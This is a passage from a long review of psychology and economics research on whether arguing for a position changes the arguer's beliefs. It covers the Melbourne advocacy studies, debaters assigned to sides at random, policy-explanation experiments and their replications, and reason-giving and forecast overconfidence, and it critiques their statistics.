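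Attitudes in the whole first sample were about as spread out after the students argued (standard deviation 1.88) as before (1.83). If arguing had moved every advocate a little toward neutral, the spread would have shrunk. Instead, students who moved toward neutral were balanced by others who moved away from it or crossed to the opposite side. Regression to the mean produces this pattern, although arguing could also produce it by affecting students in different ways.

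Excluding neutral students is reasonable, but it makes regression more of a problem, because chance shifts toward neutral are then more likely to be counted than chance shifts away from it. A student who very slightly favors the law might answer +1 on one occasion and 0 on another. If she answers +1 first, she is included and her later 0 counts as depolarization, but if she answers 0 first, she is excluded and her later +1 isn't counted.

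Students with the most extreme initial attitudes moved the most toward neutral. In the first study, each additional point of initial extremity was associated with 0.71 points more movement toward neutral, after Abeywickrama controlled for initial certainty and some other differences. In the second, the figure was 0.41. The scale's ceiling and regression to the mean both contribute to this pattern, but with a correlation of 0.85 between measurements, the simple rule for regression predicts a slope of only 0.15.

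The slope may have been steeper because the first answers formed two clusters, one on each side. People in a divided population may regress toward the average of their own side, so someone at +3 moves inward and someone at +1 moves outward. Regression would then explain more of the difference between extreme and mild students but less of the average fall, since the two movements partly cancel. The estimate of 0.3 is therefore approximate, and arguing itself may have moderated some of the most extreme advocates.

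The results make a large polarizing effect unlikely, at least for a single round of writing. If arguing had made students 0.3 points more extreme, regression to the mean would have had to pull them back by more than 0.6 points to produce the observed fall. That would require a retest correlation below about 0.7, which seems low for two answers to the same question in one session.

### The case for having no control group

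Abeywickrama argues that the first two studies did not need a control group because they were about what happens when people argue for their own side, not about how arguing compares with not arguing. This is reasonable when the aim is to find out which advocates move furthest. But a claim that arguing makes people less extreme depends on what would have happened if they had not argued, and the studies provide no evidence of that.

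Abeywickrama also considers whether asking for the same attitude twice could have distorted the results. Downing and colleagues had found that repeatedly expressing an attitude makes it more extreme, so repetition should have worked against the observed fall in extremity. This answers the concern about repetition well but does not address regression to the mean.

A study with a control group would need about 565 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 points, if individual scores varied as much as they did in Melbourne.

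Abeywickrama is more cautious about whether advocacy generally leads to depolarization. Depolarization appeared in the first, second and fourth studies, which all asked Australian students about the heating limit, but not in the last three, which recruited adults through Amazon's online platform for paid tasks. The topic alone cannot explain the difference, because two of those three also asked about the heating limit. In those two, the reported averages and standard deviations suggest that second answers were, if anything, slightly further from neutral than first answers. Abeywickrama considers age and political orientation as explanations but finds little support for either.

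The studies also took place online, and participants reported their attitudes right after arguing once. Any change may have faded by the next day, or might have grown if they had argued again.

### Doubts about one's own arguments

Abeywickrama attributes the fall in extremity to students' lack of confidence in what they had written. After the second attitude question, students rated the strength of their arguments, their effort and their confidence in their thoughts. Abeywickrama combined these and similar ratings into a single score. In both studies, students with lower scores moved further toward neutral.

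This is what the self-validation hypothesis predicts, but the relationship was weak. A difference of one standard deviation in confidence went with a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations in polarization. In the first study, the relationship was not quite statistically significant until Abeywickrama left out a measure that combined confidence with how favourable people's thoughts were.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. A student whose attitude has already softened may look back at her arguments and judge them weak. Another may care little about heating, and so both think poorly of her arguments and give unstable answers to the attitude question. Unstable answers regress more toward the mean, so her attitude would seem to moderate even if her doubts had no effect on it. The same applies to students who were less certain of their attitudes at the start, who also moved further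 inward.

In the second study, among students who enjoyed effortful thinking, those with lower confidence tended to become less extreme by a greater amount. This pattern was not clear among students who did not enjoy such thinking. Abeywickrama suggests that people who like to think are more willing to revise a view when they find their own arguments disappointing. However, this difference between students accounted for only about 1% of the variation in polarization scores.

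Confidence predicted students' intentions to persuade other people much better. A difference of one standard deviation in confidence went with a difference of 0.46 standard deviations in those intentions. An employee who is pleased with her defence of a release may therefore be keener to repeat it to others, even if her support for the release has hardly changed.

### Moral and practical arguments

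An employee could defend a release on moral grounds, by saying the company has a duty to the people it would help, or on practical grounds, by saying a month's delay would cost more than it was worth. Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues compared these two kinds of argument in three studies, reported in *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization*.

In the first study, 255 Americans argued about how many migrants the United States should accept. The experimenters randomly assigned them to write either moral or practical arguments, and used software to compare their wording with lists of words associated with moral values. Those assigned moral arguments used more moral language. The study did not measure their attitudes afterwards, so it shows only that people followed the instructions.

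The second study included 218 Australian students who supported or opposed the heating limit. Students who wrote moral arguments did not polarize significantly more than those who wrote practical ones. Abeywickrama and colleagues still concluded that moral language mattered. Students told to argue morally used more language about loyalty, authority and purity, and those who used more of this language polarized slightly more (a correlation of 0.17).

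An instruction can have an indirect effect like this without an overall effect, if something else offsets it. But the evidence is fragile. In the same analysis, language about care and fairness was associated with slightly less polarization, although the two kinds of language had a correlation of 0.88. When two measures are that closely correlated, small chance variations in the data can determine which one seems to matter. Students also chose their own words, so those who were already becoming more extreme may have written in more moral terms.

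The link between this kind of moral language and polarization did not replicate in the third study, in which 115 Americans argued about migration. The correlation was 0.01. The earlier finding could still be right, because a study of that size has less than an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.17. When Abeywickrama and colleagues pooled the two studies, the correlation was 0.12 and just reached significance. But they decided to pool them only after seeing the results, and a pooled correlation does not show that moral language causes polarization.

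They suggest that attitudes to migration may be harder to shift than attitudes to a heating limit because they rest more on moral conviction. Participants did report a stronger moral basis for their views on migration. If the suggestion is right, moral arguments may polarize people mainly on subjects they don't yet see as moral questions. The studies can't test this because they differed in country, participants' age and sample size as well as topic.

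There is better evidence that moral arguments affect what people intend to do next. In the third study, people who had written moral arguments were more eager to persuade others and more hopeful of succeeding than those who had written practical ones. The standardized effect was about 0.4. Because people were randomly assigned, the instructions probably caused the difference, but with only 115 people its size is very uncertain.

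### Attacking the other side or defending one's own

In the last two studies, people wrote about the heating limit for a reader who disagreed with them. The experimenters told some to explain only why their own view was right and the others to explain only why the opposing view was wrong. People often face this choice when they argue in public. An employee defending a release, for example, can describe its benefits or criticize the case for delay.

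The choice made no detectable difference to polarization among the 125 people in the first study or the 178 in the second. In the first study, certainty rose by about the same amount in both groups. Attackers had more negative thoughts while writing, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in their arguments.

Abeywickrama did find a difference in what people wanted to read afterwards. In the first study, participants could ask for information supporting the law, information opposing it, both or neither. Among people who asked for only one kind, the odds of choosing the side they disagreed with were about three times as high for attackers as for defenders. This comparison includes only about 41 people, because two-thirds of participants asked for both kinds or neither. The difference did not appear in the larger second study.

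In that second study, attackers said they were more interested than defenders in learning and in having an accurate view. Abeywickrama suggests that criticizing an opposing position makes people notice how little they know about it. People who reported more of this interest were also more willing to choose a discussion partner who disagreed with them, and thought better of their opponents. But attackers as a group were no more likely than defenders to choose such a partner. Since nobody assigned people to have this interest, its link with the choice of partner may only mean that some people are more open-minded than others, whichever way they argue.

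## Experienced debaters with randomly assigned sides

Every group in the Melbourne studies argued, so the studies could not separate the effect of arguing from regression to the mean. Debating tournaments offer a different comparison, because the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against each motion. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), the economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021.

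The debaters were mostly students, with an average age of 21.5 and more than two years of debating experience. In each round they learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without researching the topic. Two teams of two argued for the motion (the proposition) and two argued against it (the opposition). After about an hour, adjudicators ranked the teams. The four tournaments covered 19 motions.

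Debaters at a tournament know that their sides are random, so being given a side doesn't suggest to them that it is correct. People in a laboratory may suspect that the experimenter gave them a position because the evidence supports it.

### Facts, confidence and donations

Schwardmann and colleagues measured three things about each motion. One motion was that the House regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement.

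For factual beliefs, debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, such as that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. If true, this would help the proposition. For confidence, they gave the probability that proposition teams would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Because this excluded their own debate, faith in their own speaking skills should not have affected the answer. For donations, they chose one of nine ways to split a sum of up to 10 euros between a charity that campaigns for free movement and a charity unconnected with the motion.

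The researchers scored all three measures so that higher numbers favoured the proposition. For example, if a statement helped the opposition, a debater who gave it a 30% chance of being true received a score of 70.

Debaters could win money for accurate probabilities. With the truth scored as 1 or 0 and the report as a number between 0 and 1, the rule was

chance of winning the prize = 1 - (truth - report)².

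Under this rule, a debater is most likely to win if she reports what she actually believes. For example, if she believes a statement is 63% likely to be true, she has a 76.7% chance of winning if she says 63%, but only a 69.9% chance if she says 89%.

None of the three measures directly records whether a debater supports the motion, though donations come closest. "Confidence" here is a prediction about how other teams will do, so it is neither certainty about one's own attitude nor thought confidence.

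### Gaps between the two sides

At the start of each tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides' average factual beliefs were almost identical (50.2 and 50.1). After 15 minutes of preparation, the averages had diverged.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | As a standardized effect | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 0.26 | 5.1 |
| Confidence (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 0.23 | 7.9 (online only) |
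| Donations (nine steps) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The first two gaps before the debate are far too large to be chance, but the gap in donations could be. Before the debate, debaters at the in-person tournaments favoured charities on their own side by about 0.3 steps, while online debaters did not favour them. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters rushed the donation question, which was the last and most complicated in the survey. That is plausible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

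The 7.2-point gap is between the two sides, so it does not show how far each side moved. If both sides moved equally far from where they would otherwise have been, the average shift was 3.6 points. One side could also have moved 7.2 points while the other did not move at all.

The adjudicators' answers help show which is more likely. At the online tournaments, adjudicators answered the same factual questions just before each debate, without having prepared a case for either side. Their average was 54.6, between the opposition's 51.5 and the proposition's 60.5. The footnote that reports these figures has the two sides' averages the other way round, but this seems to be a slip, because the raw gap at the online tournaments was 8.9 points in the direction that suited each side, almost exactly the difference between 51.5 and 60.5.

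Taken at face value, the proposition averaged 5.9 points above the adjudicators and the opposition 3.1 points below them. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that both sides shifted equally. The data are compatible with this, since the adjudicators' average is only 1.4 points from the midpoint between the two sides, a difference chance could easily produce. But the adjudicators are an imperfect control group because they were not randomly chosen from among the debaters. They tend to be more experienced and may know more about the topics.

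The shift also varied greatly between motions. For a motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the standardized gap in factual beliefs was 0.83. For one on seizing empty homes during a housing shortage, it was -0.28, meaning that debaters' beliefs favored their own side less than their opponents' beliefs did. The freedom of movement motion produced a gap of 0.45 in factual beliefs but only 0.09 in confidence. Across motions, a large gap on one measure did not predict a large gap on another. A study with a single topic, such as the Melbourne heating limit, could therefore get a very different result with another topic.

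### An hour of opposing arguments

Debaters heard the other side's case for about half an hour from skilled opponents who were trying to win. At the online tournaments, the average debater could think of 2.8 good arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 after it. But the gaps between the two sides did not change significantly. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed by about two points, while the other two gaps widened slightly.

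The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could have missed a smaller reduction. The debate may also have had opposing effects, since debaters heard objections but also spent the hour stating their own position, and repeatedly expressing a view can make it more extreme.

The effect on factual beliefs lasted at least until the second day of the online tournaments. When debaters answered the same factual questions again that day, the gap between those who had argued for and against each motion was still 4.1 points. This is a demanding test, because people who remember their first answer may want to repeat it. Most of the debaters had also argued about other motions in between. Nobody measured whether the gap remained a week later.

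### Money and experience

At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly set the prize for each question at 5 or 50 euros to see whether debaters would correct themselves if mistakes cost more. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the larger prize considerably reduced either gap.

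Even the large prize penalized small distortions only weakly. Because the rule squares the error, moving a well-calibrated answer by 4 percentage points lowers the chance of winning by only 0.04², or 0.16 percentage points. On a 50-euro prize, that is an expected loss of 8 cents, and only one of a debater's 50-euro answers counted for payment. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate a much higher cost, about 2 euros per question, by comparing debaters' 65.3% chance of winning with adjudicators' 69.3%, but a difference that large probably also reflects the adjudicators' greater knowledge. Debaters' beliefs shifted even when accuracy earned them a little money, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a wrong belief could cost them a month's income.

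Experience made more difference, though only to factual beliefs.

| Group | Gap in factual beliefs | Gap in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer years of debating than the median | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| More years than the median | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Less past success than the median | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| More past success than the median | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Experienced debaters may have learned not to let their side influence their factual beliefs, while still overrating the case they have just prepared. But people are not randomly assigned to years of debating, and those who stay in it may always have been less prone to the bias. *Self-Persuasion* also found no link between past success and the shift in factual beliefs in an analysis of only the first two tournaments, which is another reason to treat the later result cautiously.

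### Adjudicators expected the bias

The researchers asked adjudicators at the online tournaments to predict the average answers on each side. The adjudicators expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs and 7.7 points in confidence, and the actual gaps were 7.8 and 7.2. Their predictions of which motions would produce larger gaps had correlations of about 0.4 with the results. They also expected a gap in donations, but the online debaters showed none.

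Adjudicators are usually experienced debaters themselves, so people in this community evidently know that arguing for a side changes debaters' beliefs. That knowledge did not prevent the effect. However, nobody asked debaters whether they thought it applied to them, and people expect a bias in others more easily than they notice it in themselves. Asking adjudicators to predict each side separately may also have suggested to them that the sides would differ.

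Debaters who knew what the study was about might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked at the end of the study, about 19% of those who offered a guess about its purpose came close to the main hypothesis. Leaving these debaters out hardly changed the results measured before the debate.

### Smaller than in the laboratory

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier studies in which people had a reason to persuade or negotiate with others. The average standardized effect was 0.87 in those studies and 0.18 across the three measures in the debating study, or about 21% as large. The near-zero result for donations lowers the debating average considerably. For factual beliefs alone, the debating effect was about 30% of the earlier average.

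Effects vary widely across the earlier studies. In two of them, people who advised others on investments could earn a commission for recommending one of the options, and the effects on their own views were 1.15 and 1.52. In two others, people tried to convince others that they had done well on a test, and the effects on their beliefs about their own performance were only 0.31 and 0.11. The average therefore depends heavily on which studies one includes. None of the seven involved people arguing for a political view they already held.

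The smaller effect at tournaments has several possible explanations. Journals tend to publish large effects, and when other researchers repeated one of the seven studies, a negotiation over a fictitious trial, the average effect was about half the original. Laboratory researchers can also choose a case with evidence ambiguous enough to leave plenty of room for bias, whereas the debating study averaged over many topics, including some that produced no shift. Finally, experienced debaters may be less susceptible than the usual laboratory participants. The comparison cannot show how much each of these contributes, but it suggests that real advocates will shift a good deal less than laboratory results would predict.

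### Biased argument search

Schwardmann and colleagues test biased argument search more directly than any other explanation. Debaters reported how many good arguments they had come up with for each side during the 15 minutes, and on average they had almost one more for their own side. At the online tournaments, they had about 3.6 for their own side and 2.8 for the other. When counting only arguments they considered very strong, they had about half an argument more for their own side.

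These debaters would be making a mistake if they didn't correct for this imbalance. Each of them knows that a coin flip could have put her on the other side, in which case she would probably have come up with about 3.6 arguments for that side and 2.8 for this one. So she can learn almost nothing about the motion from the imbalance in her list, unless it is larger or smaller than is usual for debaters.

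The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each gap came from the arguments. The intermediate variable was the proportion of a debater's arguments that favoured the proposition.

| Measure | Total gap | Part that ran through arguments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 1.0 points | 14% |
| Confidence | 5.9 points | 2.6 points | 44% |
| Donations | 0.11 steps | 0.07 steps | 58% |

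Only the result for confidence is solid. The 1.0 points for factual beliefs and the figure for donations could both be due to chance. The 58% is a share of a total that may be zero. The same calculation on the online tournaments alone, where the total was slightly negative, gave a share of -58%, which is meaningless.

It makes sense that arguments matter more for confidence than for factual beliefs. Confidence is a prediction about which side will win debates, so the number of good arguments on each side is relevant. But a debater could think of several more arguments against free movement without learning anything about whether more than 35% of British people disliked the Schengen Area in 2018.

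As in the research on thought confidence, nobody randomly assigned the intermediate variable, so all three shares depend on the strong assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both the arguments and the answers of people on the same side. A debater who privately regrets freedom of movement may find it easier to think of arguments against it and may also expect those arguments to win. The analysis would then attribute to the arguments an effect of her earlier opinion. If debaters count their arguments carelessly, on the other hand, the arguments would look less important than they are.

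To support the assumption, the researchers report that among debaters on the same side, the proportion of arguments for the proposition had a correlation of only 0.06 with factual beliefs. This is weak support, because one would also expect a correlation near zero if the arguments had no effect on those beliefs. The low correlation fits the small share in the table and suggests that most of the shift in factual beliefs has another cause.

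One possible explanation is self-deception. Some theorists propose that people come to believe their own case because sincere speakers are more convincing, so the belief could form before they find arguments for it. This theory implies that debaters whose beliefs suit their side should do better. Adjudicators did give slightly higher scores to debaters whose factual beliefs at the start of the tournament happened to suit the side they later drew, but the relationship was not quite statistically significant. Even if it is real, it shows only that sincere belief is useful, and people could still acquire the belief as a by-product of looking for arguments.

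### People who chose their side

Most advocates outside tournaments choose what to argue for, or at least whom to argue for. In comments published by Carnegie Mellon University, Schwardmann suggests that the study helps explain how politicians' beliefs may evolve. Whether it does depends on how far a result from debaters with randomly assigned sides applies to people who already agree with the side they argue for.

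A debater whose side was drawn at random has little reason to infer from her own speech that she believes it, and she did not choose a position that conflicts with her views. Self-perception and dissonance therefore seem unlikely to explain much of the shift. Volunteers also look for arguments on one side, so this search should affect them too, including an employee who defends her company's releases. A volunteer might also infer from her choice to speak that she believes what she says, which would add to the effect.

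But we can't tell from the gap between sides what happened to debaters who already agreed with their side. If half the debaters on each side already agreed with it, different combinations of changes among those who agreed and those who didn't could produce the observed gap in factual beliefs.

| Average shift toward their side among those who agreed with it | Among those who disagreed | Gap between sides |
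|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| -2.0 | 9.2 | 7.2 |

In the last row, people who argued for a view they already held became more moderate, as may have happened in Melbourne. A larger shift among people who disagreed with their side hid this effect. A shift toward one's side can also make a belief more moderate, as when a debater goes from 30% to 34% confident in a fact that favors their side.

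Comparing only debaters who started with the same opinion would not solve the problem. Among those who favoured a motion, proposition speakers argued for their own view and opposition speakers argued against it, so the gap between them would still combine the two kinds of shift.

The 2019 version of *Self-Persuasion* includes one analysis of debaters whose factual beliefs already suited the side they later drew. After the debate, their beliefs were 1.7 points further from the median belief than before, compared with 1.4 points among all debaters. The researchers describe this analysis as clearly underpowered, and the 1.7 points could be chance. The analysis also measures how spread out beliefs were, not which way anyone moved, and does not compare these debaters with those whose beliefs did not suit their side. Someone can also guess that a survey statistic is true without agreeing with the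 motion it would support.

Debaters' politics provide another hint. Before the debate, people whose left-right leaning matched the proposition's gave answers to the factual questions that were 4.6 points more favourable to it than other people's. After the debate, the difference was 1.4 points. It could have shrunk because people who argued against their politics moved further than people who argued in line with them, or because everyone simply learned from hearing both sides, which is closer to the researchers' own reading. The drop of 3.2 points may also be partly or wholly chance, since it is only about one and a half times its standard error if the two estimates are independent.

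The data are public, so other researchers can look for such differences. In 2024, Roberto Brunetti wrote a report on replicating *Self-Persuasion*. The adjudicators' answers could serve as a rough control group for the online tournaments, but a proper test would require asking debaters at the start whether they support each motion and having some of them prepare for neither side.

People who choose their side differ from these debaters in other ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. They may have chosen it because they already held factual beliefs that favor it, which leaves less room for a shift. They may also know the subject well, whereas most debaters could only guess at the statistics in the survey. If a volunteer thinks of more arguments for her side than against it, this may be partly because her side really has more, which could be why she chose it. She therefore has more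 reason than a debater to trust the imbalance. But because her side wasn't randomly assigned, she may also be less likely to consider that she could have been just as convinced of the opposite.

The debaters also changed topics every round and often had to argue for the side opposed to their politics. Someone who speaks for the same cause for years does neither, so her views could shift by much more than 3.6 points if the effect builds up from one speech to the next.

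## Listing reasons for policies and forecasts

The debaters' factual beliefs shifted toward their side, but their donations hardly did. Similarly, an employee defending a release judges that its benefits are worth the risks and forecasts that it will go well. These views could change separately, since she could become surer of the forecast without valuing the benefits more. Events can show that her forecast was wrong, but they can't settle how much an extra month of testing is worth. Most research on such judgements concerns opinions about public policies, while most research on forecasts concerns how probable people think something is.

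### Explaining how a policy works

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, proposed that people hold extreme views on policies partly because they overestimate how well they understand the policies. Someone who tries to explain step by step how a carbon trading scheme would reduce emissions may discover that she can't. If she only has to say why she supports it, she can answer that polluters ought to pay, which requires no knowledge of how the scheme works.

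In Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies and then explained how two of them work. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The 87 who had also stated their positions beforehand became slightly more moderate. Their average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 points to 1.28, out of a possible 3. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation here than in the Melbourne studies, because Fernbach and colleagues kept neutral people in the analysis and measured everyone's absolute distance from neutral, so chance shifts toward and away from neutral should roughly cancel.

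The second experiment is more relevant to advocacy because it included 65 people who listed reasons for their positions. On average, their positions became neither more nor less extreme, while those of 47 people who explained how the policies work became more moderate. But 65 people are too few to rule out a small effect. If their answers varied as much as those in the first experiment, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.17 points, which is more than the 0.13 points by which explaining had moderated people's positions. Fernbach and colleagues report the difference between the two groups as significant, but their test statistic implies that chance would produce a difference this large about 5.1% of the time, just over the usual limit of 5%.

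Among the people who listed reasons, those who gave an evaluation of the policy as a reason did become more extreme. Writing that a policy is a bad idea comes close to restating one's position, and Downing and colleagues had found that repetition alone can make stated attitudes more extreme. However, people chose what to write, and those whose attitudes were already becoming more extreme may have been more likely to write an evaluation.

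A third experiment gave 92 people a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or donate to a group campaigning on the policy. Among people with the strongest initial positions, those who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who had explained how the policy works. Everyone did one or the other, so listing reasons may have encouraged donations, or explaining may have discouraged them.

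### Larger repetitions

*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three preregistered replications. Two repeated the original study's second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one repeated the third, with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. As before, explaining a policy made people rate their understanding lower, but it did not moderate their positions. An employee might therefore discover that she can't explain how her company's safety tests work and still support the release just as strongly.

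People who justified their existing beliefs came to hold them more strongly. This suggests that Fernbach's group of 65 was too small to show an effect of listing reasons, but the effect is probably modest. If the 405 people split evenly between the two tasks, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a standardized difference of 0.28 in how much the two groups changed, and it found no significant difference. Fernbach's design also has no group that only rates the policies twice, so some of the strengthening could come from restating a position.

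*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reported the opposite of Fernbach's result in Hong Kong. Across three replications and extensions with 5,139 people, positions were more extreme when people explained their understanding of a policy. The issues were more controversial than Fernbach's and the city had recently had a political conflict, so people may have treated a request to explain as an invitation to take sides.

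*Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2025) compared people who wrote reasons with people who did not. Neither Fernbach nor the replications of the second experiment had made this comparison. In January 2022, 3,010 people in the UK gave their positions on four of six issues, such as the minimum wage and the top rate of income tax. A random half first had to write as many reasons as possible for their view. Blumenau repeated the procedure in May and June with 2,545 of the same people and 1,438 new ones.

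People chose from five ordered options, ranging, for example, from a much lower top tax rate to a much higher one. Blumenau measured polarization as the average distance between people's answers and the average answer. The table shows how much larger this distance was among people who wrote reasons. The intervals show the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data.

| Sample | Difference, in steps between options | 95% interval |
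|---|---|---|
| First sample, January | 0.000 | -0.029 to 0.033 |
| First sample, May and June | 0.016 | -0.024 to 0.051 |
| New sample, May and June | 0.024 | -0.019 to 0.073 |

Even the largest difference in these intervals is less than a tenth of a step. People seem to have taken the task seriously. Those who wrote reasons typically wrote 15 to 22 words and spent 69 seconds on an issue before choosing a position, compared with 6 seconds for the others.

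Blumenau measured disagreement between people and did not track individual attitudes. But disagreement should have risen if supporters and opponents had both become more extreme, and other measures of polarization gave the same result. Writing reasons slightly increased disagreement about unemployment support and slightly reduced it about the top tax rate, which the averages do not show. Blumenau did not measure certainty, so people could have become more certain of their positions without changing them.

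A model by the political scientist John Zaller predicts that listing reasons will moderate people. In this model, people answer a question by averaging the considerations that happen to come to mind. If single considerations have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* independent ones has a standard deviation of

σ / √*n*.

If individual considerations have a standard deviation of 2 points, answers that rest on one consideration would vary by 2 points, and answers that rest on four would vary by 1. People who think of more considerations should therefore give answers that are less extreme and change less from month to month. Tesser's theory of silent thought predicts more extreme answers, because new thoughts tend to fit the attitude a person already has. Blumenau found neither pattern. The correlation between people's January answers and their later ones was only 0.007 higher among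 those who wrote reasons. The two processes could have cancelled out, but doing so almost exactly in all three comparisons would be a coincidence.

### Asking people why they feel as they do

Blumenau asked people for reasons that supported their views. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues instead asked people to analyse why they felt as they did, which can also bring up reasons against. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) argues that people often don't know what causes their feelings, so they name whatever is plausible and easy to put into words. Someone who enjoys a Monet painting may be able to say only that haystacks are boring and some of the colours are unpleasant. She may then like it less, because her attitude moves toward the one her reasons imply.

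They tested this with 43 female students and five posters. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Those who gave reasons rated two posters of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh about one point lower on a nine-point scale than the others did, and three humorous posters about 1.6 points higher. When each student could take a poster home, 64% of those who gave reasons chose a painting, compared with 95% of the others. About 25 days later, those who gave reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

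Among the students who analysed their reasons, the average ratings of both kinds of poster were closer to the middle of the scale. The students rated the posters only once, so we can't tell how far anyone's view moved, although the pattern resembles depolarization. Wilson's theory also doesn't predict moderation in general. It predicts that a student would become more favourable if the reasons that came to mind were more favourable than her initial feeling.

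This kind of change may not last. Wilson and colleagues argue that people gradually return to their usual way of judging something, which would explain why some students came to regret their posters. If the same is true of a spokesperson who adopts a new attitude while drafting a statement, the new attitude would show up in a survey that afternoon but be gone a month later.

Knowing more about a subject may protect people from changing their attitudes when they list reasons. In a 1989 study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of people who knew a lot. The less knowledgeable people thought of more mixed reasons, which were more likely to imply a different attitude from the one they started with. A new spokesperson might therefore change her view of a release after finding a few convenient reasons, while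 an engineer who has worked on it for a year might find only reasons she already knows and keep her view.

Other researchers have not found this difference. In the experiment where silent thought slightly polarized attitudes and analysing reasons slightly depolarized them, Min found no evidence that the effect of analysing reasons depended on how knowledgeable people rated themselves. Blumenau found that people who gave little attention to politics responded to the task much like people who followed it closely. Wilson could still be right, because feeling knowledgeable and following politics are different from scoring well on a knowledge test. Min's participants were also spread over many combinations of task and topic, which makes such a difference hard to detect.

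### Confidence and accuracy in forecasts

Researchers can check whether extra confidence in a forecast is justified. A person is well calibrated if 90% of the statements she considers 90% likely are true, and likewise for every other probability. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) cites earlier studies in which people who were 90% confident were right only about 75% of the time.

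Suppose an employee makes 20 forecasts that a release will go well, each with 90% confidence. She expects 18 to be right, but at this rate only 15 will be. She is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and releases go badly two and a half times as often as she expects. This could be enough to reverse a decision. If a good release earns the company $1 million and a bad one costs it $5 million, the average results in millions of dollars are

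what she expects: 0.90 × 1 - 0.10 × 5 = +0.4

what happens: 0.75 × 1 - 0.25 × 5 = -0.5.

She would recommend each release believing it was worth $400,000, but the company would lose an average of $500,000. Her colleagues couldn't use one failure to show that she was overconfident, because even perfectly calibrated 90% forecasts are wrong one time in ten.

The 75% figure comes from questions about things people could already have known, but people are also overconfident in their forecasts. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, but their average confidence was 65%.

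### One reason for or one reason against

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people are overconfident because they concentrate on evidence for the answer they have chosen. They asked general knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered some questions normally and others after writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer.

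This reduced their overconfidence from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, while the proportion of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the increase in correct answers, although that increase could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. The table compares their answers to these questions with their answers to questions for which they wrote no reasons.

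| What people wrote | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason for their answer | 72.2% → 71.6% | 62.4% → 62.2% | 9.8 → 9.4 points |
| A reason against it | 71.3% → 70.4% | 63.8% → 65.3% | 7.4 → 5.2 points |
| One of each | 71.2% → 70.3% | 64.5% → 64.6% | 6.7 → 5.7 points |

The first row is closest to proattitudinal advocacy. Writing a supporting reason left confidence almost unchanged, and the reported test result implies any true rise was probably less than about one percentage point. However, writing a single reason is much less than giving a full defence, and the Sabines are a topic few people care much about.

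The evidence that writing contradicting reasons reduces overconfidence, the usual lesson from this experiment, is weaker than the first experiment might suggest. Confidence fell by about the same small amount whether people wrote a reason against their answer or one reason for it and one against. The fall in overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points could be due to chance. The significant improvement was in a different measure, the average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence.

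People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Koriat and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 66 people asked to write contradicting reasons, because they wrote only or mostly supporting ones. When people wrote one of each, the contradicting reason often just qualified the supporting one or questioned its validity. Having another 44 people write a reason for each answer before choosing, instead of after, did not help. An employee who includes a paragraph on risks in her defence may similarly write only about risks she can answer, and so gain little from it.

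Even when people had written reasons on both sides, they seemed to base their confidence mainly on the supporting ones. In the first experiment, confidence correlated at 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer and at about zero with the total strength of the reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to think of contradicting reasons lowers confidence in general, but that people still rely on supporting reasons to decide which answers they are surest of.

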